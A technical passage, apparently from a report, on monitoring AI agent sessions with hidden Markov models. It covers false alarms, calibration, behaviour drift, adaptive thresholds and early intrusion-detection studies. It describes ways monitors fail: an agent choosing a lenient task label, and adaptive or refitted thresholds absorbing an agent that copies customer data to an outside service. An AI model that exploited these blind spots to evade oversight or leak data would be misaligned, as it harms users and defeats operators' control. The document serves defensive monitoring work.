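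Even when the average false-alarm rate is right, the false alarms may fall mostly on a few kinds of work. Suppose 95% of an agent's sessions fix code and have an average score of 0.80, while 5% organise events and average 1.10 because they contain more emails, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. A threshold set on held-out sessions to give a 1% false-alarm rate is then about 1.18. One in five event sessions exceeds it, compared with about one in 17,000 coding sessions, so nearly all the false alarms concern people who organise events. Reviewers may start to dismiss those alarms, although a mass mailing would be easiest to hide in event sessions. The monitor also misses most coding sessions with a deviation that adds 0.30 to the score. Their average rises to 1.10, the same as for ordinary event sessions, and only 20% of them exceed the threshold.

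### How an HMM misdescribes an agent

In an HMM, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, however long the agent has been there. The length of a stay therefore follows a geometric distribution, in which a stay of one step is always the most likely.

Suppose an agent always reads between 8 and 12 files before it edits anything. An HMM with one state for reading would match the average of 10 steps by setting the chance of leaving that state at 10% per step. But under that model, only 20% of stays last between 8 and 12 steps. A stay of one step has a probability of 10%, compared with 3.9% for a stay of ten steps. An agent that read only one file would therefore look more normal than one that read ten.

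The model's assumption that stay lengths are geometric can also cause false alarms. Suppose 80% of reading stays last 2 steps and 20% last 42, because the agent sometimes has to read a long log. The average is still 10 steps. If the lengths are independent, five stays in a row will all last at most 2 steps 33% of the time, but the probability under the model is about 0.02%. A threshold set by simulating sessions from this model could flag a large share of ordinary work.

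An HMM carries information forward only through its state. In the two-state example, ignoring evidence from later symbols, the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of 0.3 with every step, so only 0.2% of it remains after five steps. But a user's opening instruction applies to the whole session. If the user said "look, but don't change anything", an edit at step 40 is a deviation, yet the model gives it about the same probability as in any other session. For the same reason, the sends that the user asked for in the earlier invitations example still get a high score. An HMM could retain an instruction if it had a separate group of states for each one, but this would multiply the number of states, and it would have to be possible to infer the instruction from the symbols.

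An HMM built by experts can miss structure in real behaviour. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used data on seven mice that had to choose left or right in response to an image. Neuroscientists had modelled this task with an HMM whose states represent the mouse's strategies, and it predicted 82.2% of choices. A general-purpose language model given more than 1,000 of a mouse's earlier trials predicted 86.2%. The mice's choices therefore contained patterns that the HMM did not capture, although the comparison doesn't show what they were.

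The number of states matters too. A model with too few states averages over different phases of work. At the extreme, a model with one state treats every step as an independent draw, so a session gets the same score whatever order its actions come in. If there are too many states, there is little data to estimate each one. For a list of ten symbols, 5 states require 69 free parameters and 20 states require 579. The number that best predicts held-out sessions is a sensible choice, but it may not match the number of phases in the agent's work. Two consecutive states with the same emission probabilities can represent a single phase whose length isn't geometrically distributed, so extra states may improve prediction for that reason alone.

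A model fitted to several kinds of task at once can average over them and match the agent's behaviour on none of them. Suppose an agent runs a test after 60% of its edits when coding and never runs tests when working on documents. If half of all edits come from each kind of task and the model has one state for editing, the fitted probability of a test after an edit is 30%. Tests then look more surprising than they should in coding sessions and less surprising than they should in document sessions.

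*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, proposes a check for hidden differences of this kind. The check compares how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at a task with what its average success rate would predict. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt should succeed in all five of five attempts about 3% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, it will succeed in all five attempts on 50% of tasks. An operator could similarly compare anomaly scores. If scores from repeated sessions on one task are much more similar than scores from sessions on different tasks, the model is missing something about the task.

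A transition that never occurs in the fitting sessions gets an estimated probability of zero, just as an unseen symbol does. A probability that reaches zero during Baum-Welch also stays at zero, because each round multiplies the fractional counts by the current probabilities.

### Errors from Baum-Welch

An HMM with the right structure could still be wrong because Baum-Welch settled on a poor local optimum. Researchers can study this using sequences generated by an HMM with known probabilities. Overlapping teams did so in two papers and reached rather different conclusions.

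Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Baum-Welch the correct number of states and tested how well the fitted model predicted the next symbol. Its predictions approached the best possible ones slowly and often unreliably, even on average over several random starts and 4,096 sequences. Their main example was an HMM with eight states and eight symbols.

In the later paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 75 configurations with four states and two, four or eight symbols. They again supplied the correct number of states, and ran Baum-Welch from ten random starts. They report more favourable results, with strong performance on short sequences.

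The smaller models probably explain some of the difference. An HMM with eight states and eight symbols has 119 free parameters, while the four-state models have 19 to 43. The 2026 team also tuned every method extensively. Its favourable finding is about short sequences, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that predictions improve slowly as sequences get longer.

Both papers measured how well the fitted models predicted, not whether Baum-Welch had recovered the true probabilities. An anomaly score depends only on prediction, since it is the average surprise of the next symbol. But quite different sets of probabilities can predict about equally well, so the transition probabilities may mislead a reviewer who reads them to understand an alert. Both papers also fitted each model to a single sequence of at most a few thousand symbols, whereas an operator would combine hundreds of shorter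 sessions. On the other hand, unlike an agent's traces, the artificial sequences came from an HMM with a known number of states.

Agents that stay in one phase for a long time are probably harder to model. Dai and colleagues (2025) give a bound on the data required by spectral learning, which makes predictions from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − λ₂), where the influence of an earlier state is multiplied by λ₂ at each step. If λ₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the bound becomes 50 times larger. This is a problem for a monitor because long phases also give an HMM its main advantage over a plain Markov chain.

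Spectral learning is an alternative to Baum-Welch that doesn't get stuck in local optima. In the eight-state example, its predictions approached the optimum on long sequences but were numerically unstable on short ones. For most operators, running Baum-Welch from several starting points is simpler.

### Testing whether the model fits

An operator can test some of a model's assumptions before using it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a way to do this for plain Markov chains. The procedure sorts an agent's steps into clusters, treats each cluster as a state, and counts how often the agent moves from each state to another or ends in success or failure. The chain then has to pass two tests.

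One test asks whether the next state depends only on the present one. It compares the chain with a second-order chain, which conditions on the last two states, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. The second-order chain always fits the data at least as well, so the formula penalises it for its extra parameters. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is above zero.

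The other is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of step counts in successful sessions and the one the chain predicts. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

The procedure accepted the model on all 30 sets of 300 artificial traces from a first-order chain. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not detect the misfit, but the AIC test rejected the model every time by a wide margin, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310. A model can therefore predict how long sessions last and still be wrong about the order of events within them.

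The paper then generated 400 traces imitating each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each set and tested it on the other half. The predicted share of sessions that had succeeded by any given step was off by at most 0.053, and the lowest Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value was 0.78.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. All the traces were generated from Markov chains with added noise, so the paper cautions that the results don't prove that real agents' traces are Markov. The p-values are also suspiciously high. With an exact test and a correct model, they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of seven independent values all being at least 0.776 would be about 1 in 35,000. A likely explanation is that step counts are small whole numbers with many ties, which makes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reject too rarely.

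When data are scarce, the AIC test can also favour a simple chain even if a more complex one would describe the behaviour better. With ten symbols, a first-order chain has 90 free parameters for its transitions and a second-order chain has 900, so the second-order chain is preferred only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 810. In a collection the size of Deng's, with 3,015 steps, that is 0.27 per step, almost as much as the deviation in the example with normal scores.

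The most useful check for an HMM monitor is to compare the scores of real held-out sessions with those of simulated ones, as described earlier. If the scores differ, comparing the lengths of repeated actions, the frequencies of pairs of symbols and the average score for each kind of task would help to find the cause.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

When data are scarce, the estimated probabilities are uncertain even if the model's structure is right. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* found that 95% intervals for transition probabilities on its artificial traces were typically about 0.11 wide, with a few wider than 0.3. In one framework, the estimated chance of going straight from a retry to success was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. Across that interval, the surprise of the step ranges from 2.4 to 5.5, which could change the anomaly score of a ten-step session by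 up to 0.31.

An interval HMM keeps this uncertainty in the model by giving each transition probability a range. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor based on one. Each range starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as data arrive. Suppose the starting range is 0.01 to 0.99 and the operator gives it the weight of 10 observations. If the system makes a certain transition on 3 of 10 occasions, the range becomes 0.16 to 0.65. If it does so on 30 of 100, the range becomes 0.27 to 0.36. Transitions from rarely visited states keep wide ranges.

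The interval HMM monitor estimates the risk of a safety violation, such as a collision, within a set number of steps. It considers every HMM whose probabilities fall within the model's ranges and reports the highest risk among them. The tests covered simulations of a landing aircraft and two robots, as well as a board game. In one of the robot tests, an ordinary HMM gave a lower risk than a monitor using the true probabilities on almost half the traces, while the interval HMM almost always gave a higher one. Even so, the interval HMM's false-positive rate stayed close to that of the monitor with the true probabilities on most of the benchmarks.

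This method would need changes before it could monitor an AI agent. Skurka and colleagues learned the ranges from simulated runs where the true states were visible, but an agent's states are hidden. Their guarantee also requires the model to have the right set of states. When they withheld some of the board game's variables, the interval HMM sometimes underestimated the risk. The ranges account for limited data, but they don't correct other modelling errors, such as assuming that the time spent in a state follows a geometric distribution or leaving out an earlier instruction that still affects the agent's behaviour.

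Each session would have a lowest and a highest possible anomaly score, and it is also unclear which should trigger an alert. Using the highest score is the cautious choice, but it would flag more sessions in which the agent does something rare, and many of those would be unusual but legitimate tasks. The monitor would not flag these tasks if it used the lowest score, but it would miss deviations that involve rare actions. Held-out sessions could be used to set the average false-alarm rate in either case, so intervals are worthwhile only if they catch more deviations at the same rate. Skurka and colleagues did not test this because their monitor estimates risk, not anomaly.

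### How far the remedies go

Smoothing is the usual way to reserve a small probability for unseen events. It adds a constant, α, to the count of every possible event, so an event that occurred c times in n visits to a state gets the probability (c + α)/(n + αM), where M is the number of possible events. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses α = 1. With ten possible events and 1,000 visits, an unseen event then has a surprise of 6.9, which adds about 0.6 to the score of a ten-step session. With α = 0.01, the surprise is 11.5 and the addition is about 1.1. Both additions are ten times smaller in a 100-step session. The choice of α can therefore decide whether a harmless rare action raises an alert. The best choice is the value that best predicts held-out sessions, and the threshold should be set on other sessions. Tools that appear only after fitting are a separate problem, because they change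 the behaviour itself.

Semi-Markov models replace the geometric distribution of stay lengths with one estimated for each state. A simpler approximation is to split a state into several identical ones that the agent must pass through in order. For stays that average 10 steps, a single state implies a standard deviation of 9.5 steps. Five states in a row, each with a 50% chance of moving on at each step, give the same average with a standard deviation of 3.2, and no stay can be shorter than five steps. This suits the agent that always reads 8 to 12 files, and would make an edit after a single read stand out. The agent whose stays last either 2 or 42 steps needs a freely estimated distribution instead, which requires more data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests semi-Markov models and HMMs for cases where a plain chain fails its tests, but leaves both to future work.

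An operator can keep false alarms from falling mainly on a minority of users by setting a separate threshold for each kind of task. In the example of coding and event sessions, this would bring the false-alarm rate to 1% in both groups and raise the detection of deviations in coding sessions from 20% to 75%, without any change to the HMM. But each group needs its own calibration set. A 1% rate requires at least 99 event sessions, and because only one session in 20 is an event session, the operator would have to collect about 2,000 sessions in total. A 0.1% rate would require about 20,000.

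A separate model for each task can also learn that the same action is normal in one kind of work and odd in another. This makes it the better remedy when tasks differ in the order of their actions and not just in their average score, but it needs much more data. If Deng's 347 sessions were divided equally among 20 kinds of task, each model would have about 150 steps from which to estimate 129 parameters, assuming ten states and four letters. It is therefore better to start with separate thresholds and build separate models only for the most common tasks.

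The task label should come from the user's request or from the software that started the session, because an agent that chose its own label could pick one with a lenient threshold. Types of task that are too rare for their own calibrated threshold would still need a shared threshold or routine review.

None of these remedies lets an HMM account for the details of an instruction. The operator can include a few important details in the task label, for example by separating read-only sessions from sessions where the agent may make changes. An edit in a read-only session would then get a high score, but a simple permission check would catch it without an HMM.

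## False alarms when ordinary behaviour changes

An HMM and its threshold reflect the agent's ordinary behaviour when the operator collected the data. If that behaviour later changes (non-stationarity), a model that fitted well can start to flag harmless sessions or miss deviations it used to catch.

### What changes an agent's behaviour

Operators cause many of the changes by moving to a new model version, switching the harness (also called a scaffold), rewriting the prompt or adding a tool. Other changes come from use, as the agent accumulates memories, new users arrive and existing users bring different tasks.

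The coding runs that Badertdinov and Golubev studied came from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. Sixty pairs of these combinations used the same harness but different models, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the two combinations differed on at least three of six measures of behaviour, such as the number of actions and the number of test runs. As a control, Badertdinov and Golubev split the runs of a single combination into random halves, which differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time. An operator who replaces a model with an equally successful one should therefore expect the agent's behaviour to change.

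Changing a setting can also change an agent's ordinary behaviour. On 110 shared tasks, raising Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort increased its exploring and reading from 14.4 to 27.1 actions per run, while the number of times it ran tests hardly changed. The share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. All these runs came from one coding benchmark, so the effects could be larger or smaller in other work.

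Sometimes the operator doesn't know that anything has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that companies that host models can update the weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) gives a weaker example. An effect that averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update of GPT-4o, but eight exact zeros could also mean that the test software had broken.

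Memory can change what an agent does without changing which tools it calls. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent makes a professional tool call while its memory holds irrelevant facts about the user's private life. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. They ran eight models with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. With neutral memories, 5% to 12% of critical parameters moved from their no-memory value to a worse one, depending on the model; with memories that showed a trait, 38% to 83% did.

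These figures describe a worst case, because an automated process revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios that tested the same trait, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. An HMM whose symbols record only the type of action would score the quick check and the comprehensive one the same. Each test was a single tool call, so the study doesn't show whether memories also change the order of an agent's actions.

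A new mix of tasks can cause false alarms even if the agent handles each task exactly as before. In the earlier example, the agent organised events in 5% of sessions, and about one in five of those sessions exceeded the shared threshold. If it organised events in 20% of sessions instead, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 4%.

A change in who the agent talks to can also make a monitor less accurate. Naagarajan and Streif tested agents on customer-service tasks in which a language model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o as the customer with a local open model, the AUROC of a monitor that compared the text of each run with successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The AUROC of a monitor that used the agent's internal activations did not fall (0.781 before, 0.810 after). An HMM of actions doesn't take the customer's words as input, but it would be affected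 if a different customer led the agent to act differently.

### How a change shifts the scores

After a change, the average anomaly score is the cross-entropy between the new behaviour and the old model. If p_new and p_old are the probabilities of each symbol x, then for independent steps:

average score = −Σₓ p_new(x) · log p_old(x) = H(p_new) + D(p_new ‖ p_old)

H is the entropy of the new behaviour, which measures how unpredictable it would be even to a perfect model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the extra surprise from using the old model and is never negative. For an HMM, the formula is applied to sequences instead of single symbols, and the result is divided by the sequence length. The formula gives the same result whether or not the new behaviour is authorised.

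In the two-state model, the long-run mix of 54% reads, 39% edits and 7% sends gives an average score of 0.89 if the hidden states are ignored. If an update makes the agent send progress reports, changing the mix to 50% reads, 36% edits and 14% sends, the average rises to 1.02. If the update instead makes the agent read more, changing the mix to 80% reads, 18% edits and 2% sends, the average falls to 0.72, because most actions are now reads, the action to which the old model assigns the highest probability.

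Even modest shifts in the scores greatly change the number of alerts. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and deviations add 0.30 to the score. If the mean is 1.20, the threshold is 1.43. The table shows the effect of shifts in the mean, with 10,000 sessions a day.

| Shift in mean | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Detection rate |
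|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | under 0.001% | almost none | 9% |
| −0.10 | 0.04% | about 4 | 37% |
| none | 1% | about 100 | 75% |
| +0.10 | 9% | about 920 | 95% |
| +0.20 | 37% | about 3,700 | over 99% |

Reviewers would notice an upward shift within hours, but a downward shift is more dangerous because its only sign is fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement.

Badertdinov and Golubev published the shares of actions that were file reads, file edits and inspections of the agent's own changes. With all other actions as a fourth category, these shares allow a rough estimate of the shifts that real changes might cause. The estimates below treat steps as independent and start from the same mean of 1.20 and standard deviation of 0.10. They let the standard deviation vary with session length, because an average over fewer steps fluctuates more.

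| Change | Steps per session | Shift in mean | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, lowest to highest effort | 31 to 54 | +0.04 | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code to generic harness | 40 to 33 | +0.10 | 12% |
| Opus 4.8, generic harness to Claude Code | 33 to 40 | −0.07 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 to 13 | +0.06 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 47 to 43 | −0.01 | 1% |
| The same, with a separate symbol for line-range reads | 47 to 43 | +0.37 | 90% |

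The two harness rows show that the effect on false alarms depends on the direction of the change. An agent that moves to the generic harness inspects its own changes three times as often, which raises false alarms because the old model gives these inspections a low probability. The reverse move makes inspections less frequent, so false alarms nearly disappear, but the detection rate falls from 75% to about 49%. For the GPT models, much of the increase in false alarms comes from shorter sessions.

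The last two rows concern the same update. Opus 4.6 made 6.9% of its file reads with a command that prints a chosen range of lines, and Opus 4.7 made 58.8% of its reads that way. The update would barely affect the results of a model with one symbol for all reads, but a model with a separate symbol for this command would flag nearly every session. Finer symbols therefore make the monitor more sensitive to both deviations and harmless changes in behaviour.

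### Abrupt, gradual and recurring changes

Software updates usually change behaviour abruptly. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a conventional program, a parking service, whose processor use stayed between 22% and 52% of capacity before an update and swung between zero and almost 100% afterwards.

Changes in an agent's memories and its users' habits tend to alter its behaviour gradually. If the average score rises by 0.01 a week, no single week looks unusual, but after ten weeks the false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 9%. Other changes recur, such as a batch of invoices at the end of each month.

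Hidden states can help with recurring changes, provided the fitting sessions include them. Suppose 5% of those sessions come from the end of the month, when the agent sends invoices, and the HMM has enough states to represent that work separately. A month-end session then starts in an unlikely state, which adds 3.0 to its total surprise, or about 0.07 per step over 40 steps. The later steps look normal. However, if the agent starts sending invoices mid-month without authorisation, the surprise rises by the same small amount.

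If the fitting sessions include no month-end work, the HMM has no suitable state for it. Every unfamiliar step adds to the score, so the excess doesn't shrink as the session gets longer. Adding states before fitting wouldn't help, because Baum-Welch can fit them only to behaviour in the data. The same problem arises when the agent runs on a model version that didn't exist when the operator fitted the HMM.

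### Refitting and recalibrating

The most obvious remedy is to refit the model regularly. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building a first baseline from two to four weeks of data, then updating it over weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. The guidance is sensible but contains no measurements of how well these intervals work. After an abrupt change, a monthly schedule could leave reviewers with thousands of false alerts a day for weeks.

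Rolling calibration, in which the operator keeps the old HMM but sets the threshold from the most recent sessions, reacts faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often uses this approach in its experiments. Suppose the calibration window holds the latest 999 sessions and the average score jumps by 0.20. The false-alarm rate falls from 37% to about 10% after about 100 new sessions, and to about 2% after 500. Reviewers see roughly 45 false alarms in the first 999 sessions after the jump, compared with 370 at a fixed threshold and 10 without the jump.

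Rolling calibration adjusts more slowly when scores fall, because a few old high scores are enough to keep the threshold up. If the average drops by 0.20, the threshold would have to fall from 1.43 to 1.23 to restore the 1% rate. When nine-tenths of the window consists of new sessions, it has fallen only to 1.33.

An operator who knows when the agent changed can give each version its own threshold, as was done earlier for each kind of task, instead of waiting for old sessions to leave the window. This works well for a few versions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three models, two harnesses and four effort settings make 24 combinations, which need 2,376 calibration sessions at a 1% false-alarm rate and almost 24,000 at 0.1%. Separate thresholds also don't help with updates the operator doesn't know about.

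The operator can get early data on a new version by running it alongside the old version on a fixed set of tasks before release. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, proposes measuring the share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes, such as when one answers and the other asks a human. This measure would miss a change in the content of an answer, so the paper recommends pairing it with tests of correctness. An operator using an HMM could also compare the two versions' anomaly scores on the same tasks. If the new version's scores average 0.10 higher, raising the threshold by 0.10 is a reasonable stopgap until enough real sessions arrive.

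Any comparison between an old and a new version has to allow for chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Repeated runs of the old version would show how much variation is normal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests measuring this variation separately for each class of scenario and for the state the agent has accumulated. A fresh test copy lacks the memories of an agent that has been working for a year, so it may behave differently.

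### A separate alarm for drift

A drift alarm monitors many sessions together to detect changes in their distribution, which is much easier than judging a single session. A shift of 0.10 is only one standard deviation for one session, but it is ten standard errors for the average of 100 independent sessions, which has a standard error of 0.01. But if 10 sessions in 10,000 contain a deviation that adds 0.30, they raise the overall average by only 0.0003. A clear shift in the average is therefore a sign of a widespread change, which may or may not be authorised.

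The average score can miss some changes, because a rise in one kind of action can cancel a fall in another. *Agent Drift* (2026) defines several more specific statistics that compare how often the agent uses each tool, the order of its calls and the parameter values in those calls across different periods. Comparing parameter values could reveal the memory effects that Dabas and colleagues found, if the traces record them.

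Requiring statistics to agree reduces false drift alarms but delays real ones. In the parking example, the monitor waited for three detectors to agree and raised its alarm about ten minutes after the update. That delay would be acceptable for most agents, but a single update is little evidence of how often such a monitor raises a false alarm.

The operator also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes two levels of response. An agent that exceeds the drift threshold by up to 50% keeps working while a reviewer checks it, and one that exceeds it by more has to pass a full validation before it returns to service. The rule separated ordinary agents from drifting ones perfectly in a simulation, but its calibration matched the simulated agents, and such a match is unlikely in a real deployment. For an HMM monitor, a drift alarm is most useful as a signal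 to check the deployment log, rerun the fixed tasks and recalibrate if the change is harmless.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An adaptive threshold changes after every session, without waiting for someone to diagnose the cause. If q is the threshold, α the target alert rate and η the step size, the rule is:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η · (alertₜ − α)

Here alertₜ is 1 if the session raised an alert and 0 otherwise. With α at 1% and η at 0.05, each alert raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet session lowers it by 0.0005, so one alert balances 99 quiet sessions. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) calls this rule quantile tracking. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed a closely related method that instead adjusts the percentile used to look up the threshold.

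Adding up the changes over T sessions shows why the rule works:

q_T₊₁ − q₁ = η · (number of alerts − αT)

The threshold rises by 0.20 only if there are 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 more alerts than the target. Smoothing gives every symbol a minimum probability, so anomaly scores have an upper limit and the threshold can't rise much above it. This limits the number of excess alerts, so the average alert rate approaches α as T grows, for any sequence of scores. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for Gibbs and Candès's version and notes that this guarantee puts no constraints on the distribution of the data.

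*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that a small step size adapts slowly. With η at 0.005, the threshold needs 40 extra alerts to rise by 0.20, compared with 4 when η is 0.05. But with η at 0.05, a single false alarm raises the threshold from 1.43 to 1.48, which cuts the detection rate in the example from 75% to 57%. The threshold then takes 99 quiet sessions to return to 1.43.

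More elaborate versions make this trade-off less severe. As *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) explains, conformal PID sets the step size from the recent range of scores, corrects for accumulated errors and can forecast changes. Forecasting would suit an agent with a regular month-end peak. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings because they respond differently after an abrupt change.

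The sign in the rule is essential. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), a paper on monitoring groups of AI agents, adapts the threshold of a CUSUM test. Its pseudocode has the correct rule, but the formula in its theoretical section replaces alertₜ with an indicator that is 1 when there is no alert. Under that formula, periods without alerts raise the threshold, which makes alerts rarer and raises it further, until the monitor stops raising alerts. If alerts are frequent enough at the start, the threshold falls instead and they become constant. The paper's theorem that the long-run false-alarm rate equals the target is stated for this reversed formula, and the detailed proof in the appendix has the same error.

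Even with the sign corrected, the theorem would not suit a changing agent, because the proof assumes no drift and the step size shrinks over time, to about 0.004 by step 10,000. The threshold would settle if behaviour were stable, but it would follow later changes more and more slowly. The relevant guarantee here is the one for a constant step size.

### Learning a deviation as normal

Adaptive conformal methods were designed for forecasting, where the true outcome is later observed and should have fallen inside the predicted range. Every miss is an error, so widening the range is the right response. In agent monitoring, an alert may have caught a real deviation. These methods still raise the alert threshold, because they control the total number of alerts without distinguishing true alerts from false ones.

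Suppose an agent starts copying customer data to an outside service in 20% of its sessions, and this adds 0.30 to those sessions' scores. At the fixed threshold of 1.43, the monitor catches 75% of them and alerts on about 16% of all sessions. An adaptive threshold that targets a 1% alert rate rises to about 1.66, and the monitor then catches only 5% of the copying sessions. With η at 0.05, reviewers see about five more alerts than usual while the threshold rises. That is enough if they read the alerts and act on them, but if they have a backlog, the monitor appears to have recovered from a brief burst of false alarms.

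Rolling calibration reaches the same threshold once deviating sessions fill a fifth of the window. Refitting the HMM on recent sessions also lowers the score for the copying itself, because the model is now fitted to sessions that contain it. Gradual deviations are the hardest to catch because each update moves the baseline a little and reviewers may never see a burst of alerts.

One protection is to keep a reference that never updates. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) uses a profile of an agent's behaviour at the time it was authorised. In a simulation of 300 steps, the agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% and its use of medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 70%. It never used a forbidden tool, so a rule-based check found no violation, but the distance from the original profile rose from 0.15 to 0.22. In tests of several kinds of drift, Fernandez's monitor detected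 the change within 9 to 258 steps. The agents were simulations or simple automated workflows. Legitimate changes, which the tests did not include, would also have increased the distance, so someone still has to decide which changes to accept.

A second protection is to adapt only to sessions that someone has checked. Naagarajan and Streif build their reference from runs whose success can be confirmed from later outcomes, such as the state of a database. This would exclude many failures, but an agent can complete its task and also leak data. Reviewers can remove confirmed deviations from the calibration window and skip the threshold increase after a true alert, but they won't see deviations that raised no alert. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would reveal some of these. If 20% of sessions contain the deviation, 20 random sessions have a 99% chance of including at least one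 of them, but if one in a thousand sessions contains it, the chance is only 2%.

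## Experiments with hidden Markov models on programs and computer users

In the 1990s, security researchers began fitting HMMs to the ordinary behaviour of programs and computer users, hoping that the models would assign low probabilities to break-ins. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter monitored Unix programs in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), and Lane monitored people typing commands in *Hidden Markov Models for Human/Computer Interface Modeling* (1999). In *A program anomaly intrusion detection scheme based on fuzzy inference* (2008), Hoang and Nguyen tested a hybrid detector that Hoang, Hu and Bertok had published in 2003. In *A New Take on Detecting Insider Threats* (2016), Rashid, Agrafiotis and Nurse looked for employees who had turned against their employer.

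| Study | Symbols | Hidden states | Threshold fixed before testing? | Deviations | False alarms counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrender and colleagues | System calls, about 40 kinds for most programs | 20 to 60 | No | Known attacks, mostly staged | System call |
| Lane | Words in typed commands, about 2,500 kinds | 1 to 50 | Yes | Other users' ordinary commands | Window of 100 words |
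| Hoang and Nguyen | System calls | Not stated | Unclear | Known attacks, staged | Window of 5, 11 or 15 calls |
| Rashid and colleagues | 7 or 16 kinds of computer activity | 10 to 50 | No | Simulated insiders | Week of one employee's activity |

Only Lane fixed the threshold on separate data and then reported the false-alarm rate that resulted. That rate was far above the target.

### System calls

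A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. Warrender and colleagues recorded traces of eight Unix programs, which list the system calls in order but without their arguments. Some of the ordinary traces came from live use, including fifteen months of printing at the University of New Mexico, and others from scripts that exercised a program. The attacks came from public security advisories. They included programs with a hidden back door and attacks that used up a computer's memory. Only five of the nine data sets had both attacks and ordinary traces left over for testing.

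Most of the HMMs had 40 states, roughly one for each kind of call the program made. The monitor checked each call instead of scoring whole traces by their likelihood. It kept track of every state the program could be in and flagged a call if the HMM could have produced it only through a transition or emission with a probability below a threshold. Warrender and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.0000001, then used the test results to pick one with a detection rate above 95%. Because the rule applies to individual steps, a long trace can't dilute a short attack, as it can when surprise is averaged over all steps, but a single odd step is enough to cause a false alarm.

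They compared the HMMs with three simpler methods:

- Stide lists every sequence of six consecutive calls in the ordinary traces. It raises an alert when enough of the latest 20 sequences are missing from the list.
- T-stide does the same but also counts sequences that make up less than 0.001% of the ordinary data as missing.
- RIPPER, a program that learns rules, predicts the last call in each sequence from the calls before it.

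The HMMs, stide and t-stide each had an average detection rate of 96.9%, and RIPPER had 95.3%, with each set of attack data weighted equally. RIPPER missed three traces of a login program with a back door, and the other methods missed two each. Every method caught all the other attacks, though some were easy to catch. The attack on the print program consisted of 1,001 print jobs, and an alert on any one of them counted as a detection. A monitor that flagged 1% of print jobs at random would almost certainly have detected this attack.

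The HMMs were the most accurate on average, but no method had the fewest false alarms on every program. False-alarm rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs, much more than between methods. The mail server sendmail and the New Mexico print program had the highest rates. The same print program caused fewer false alarms at MIT, where the records covered only two weeks. Warrender and colleagues suspected that the longer records contained more changes in users' behaviour and the network.

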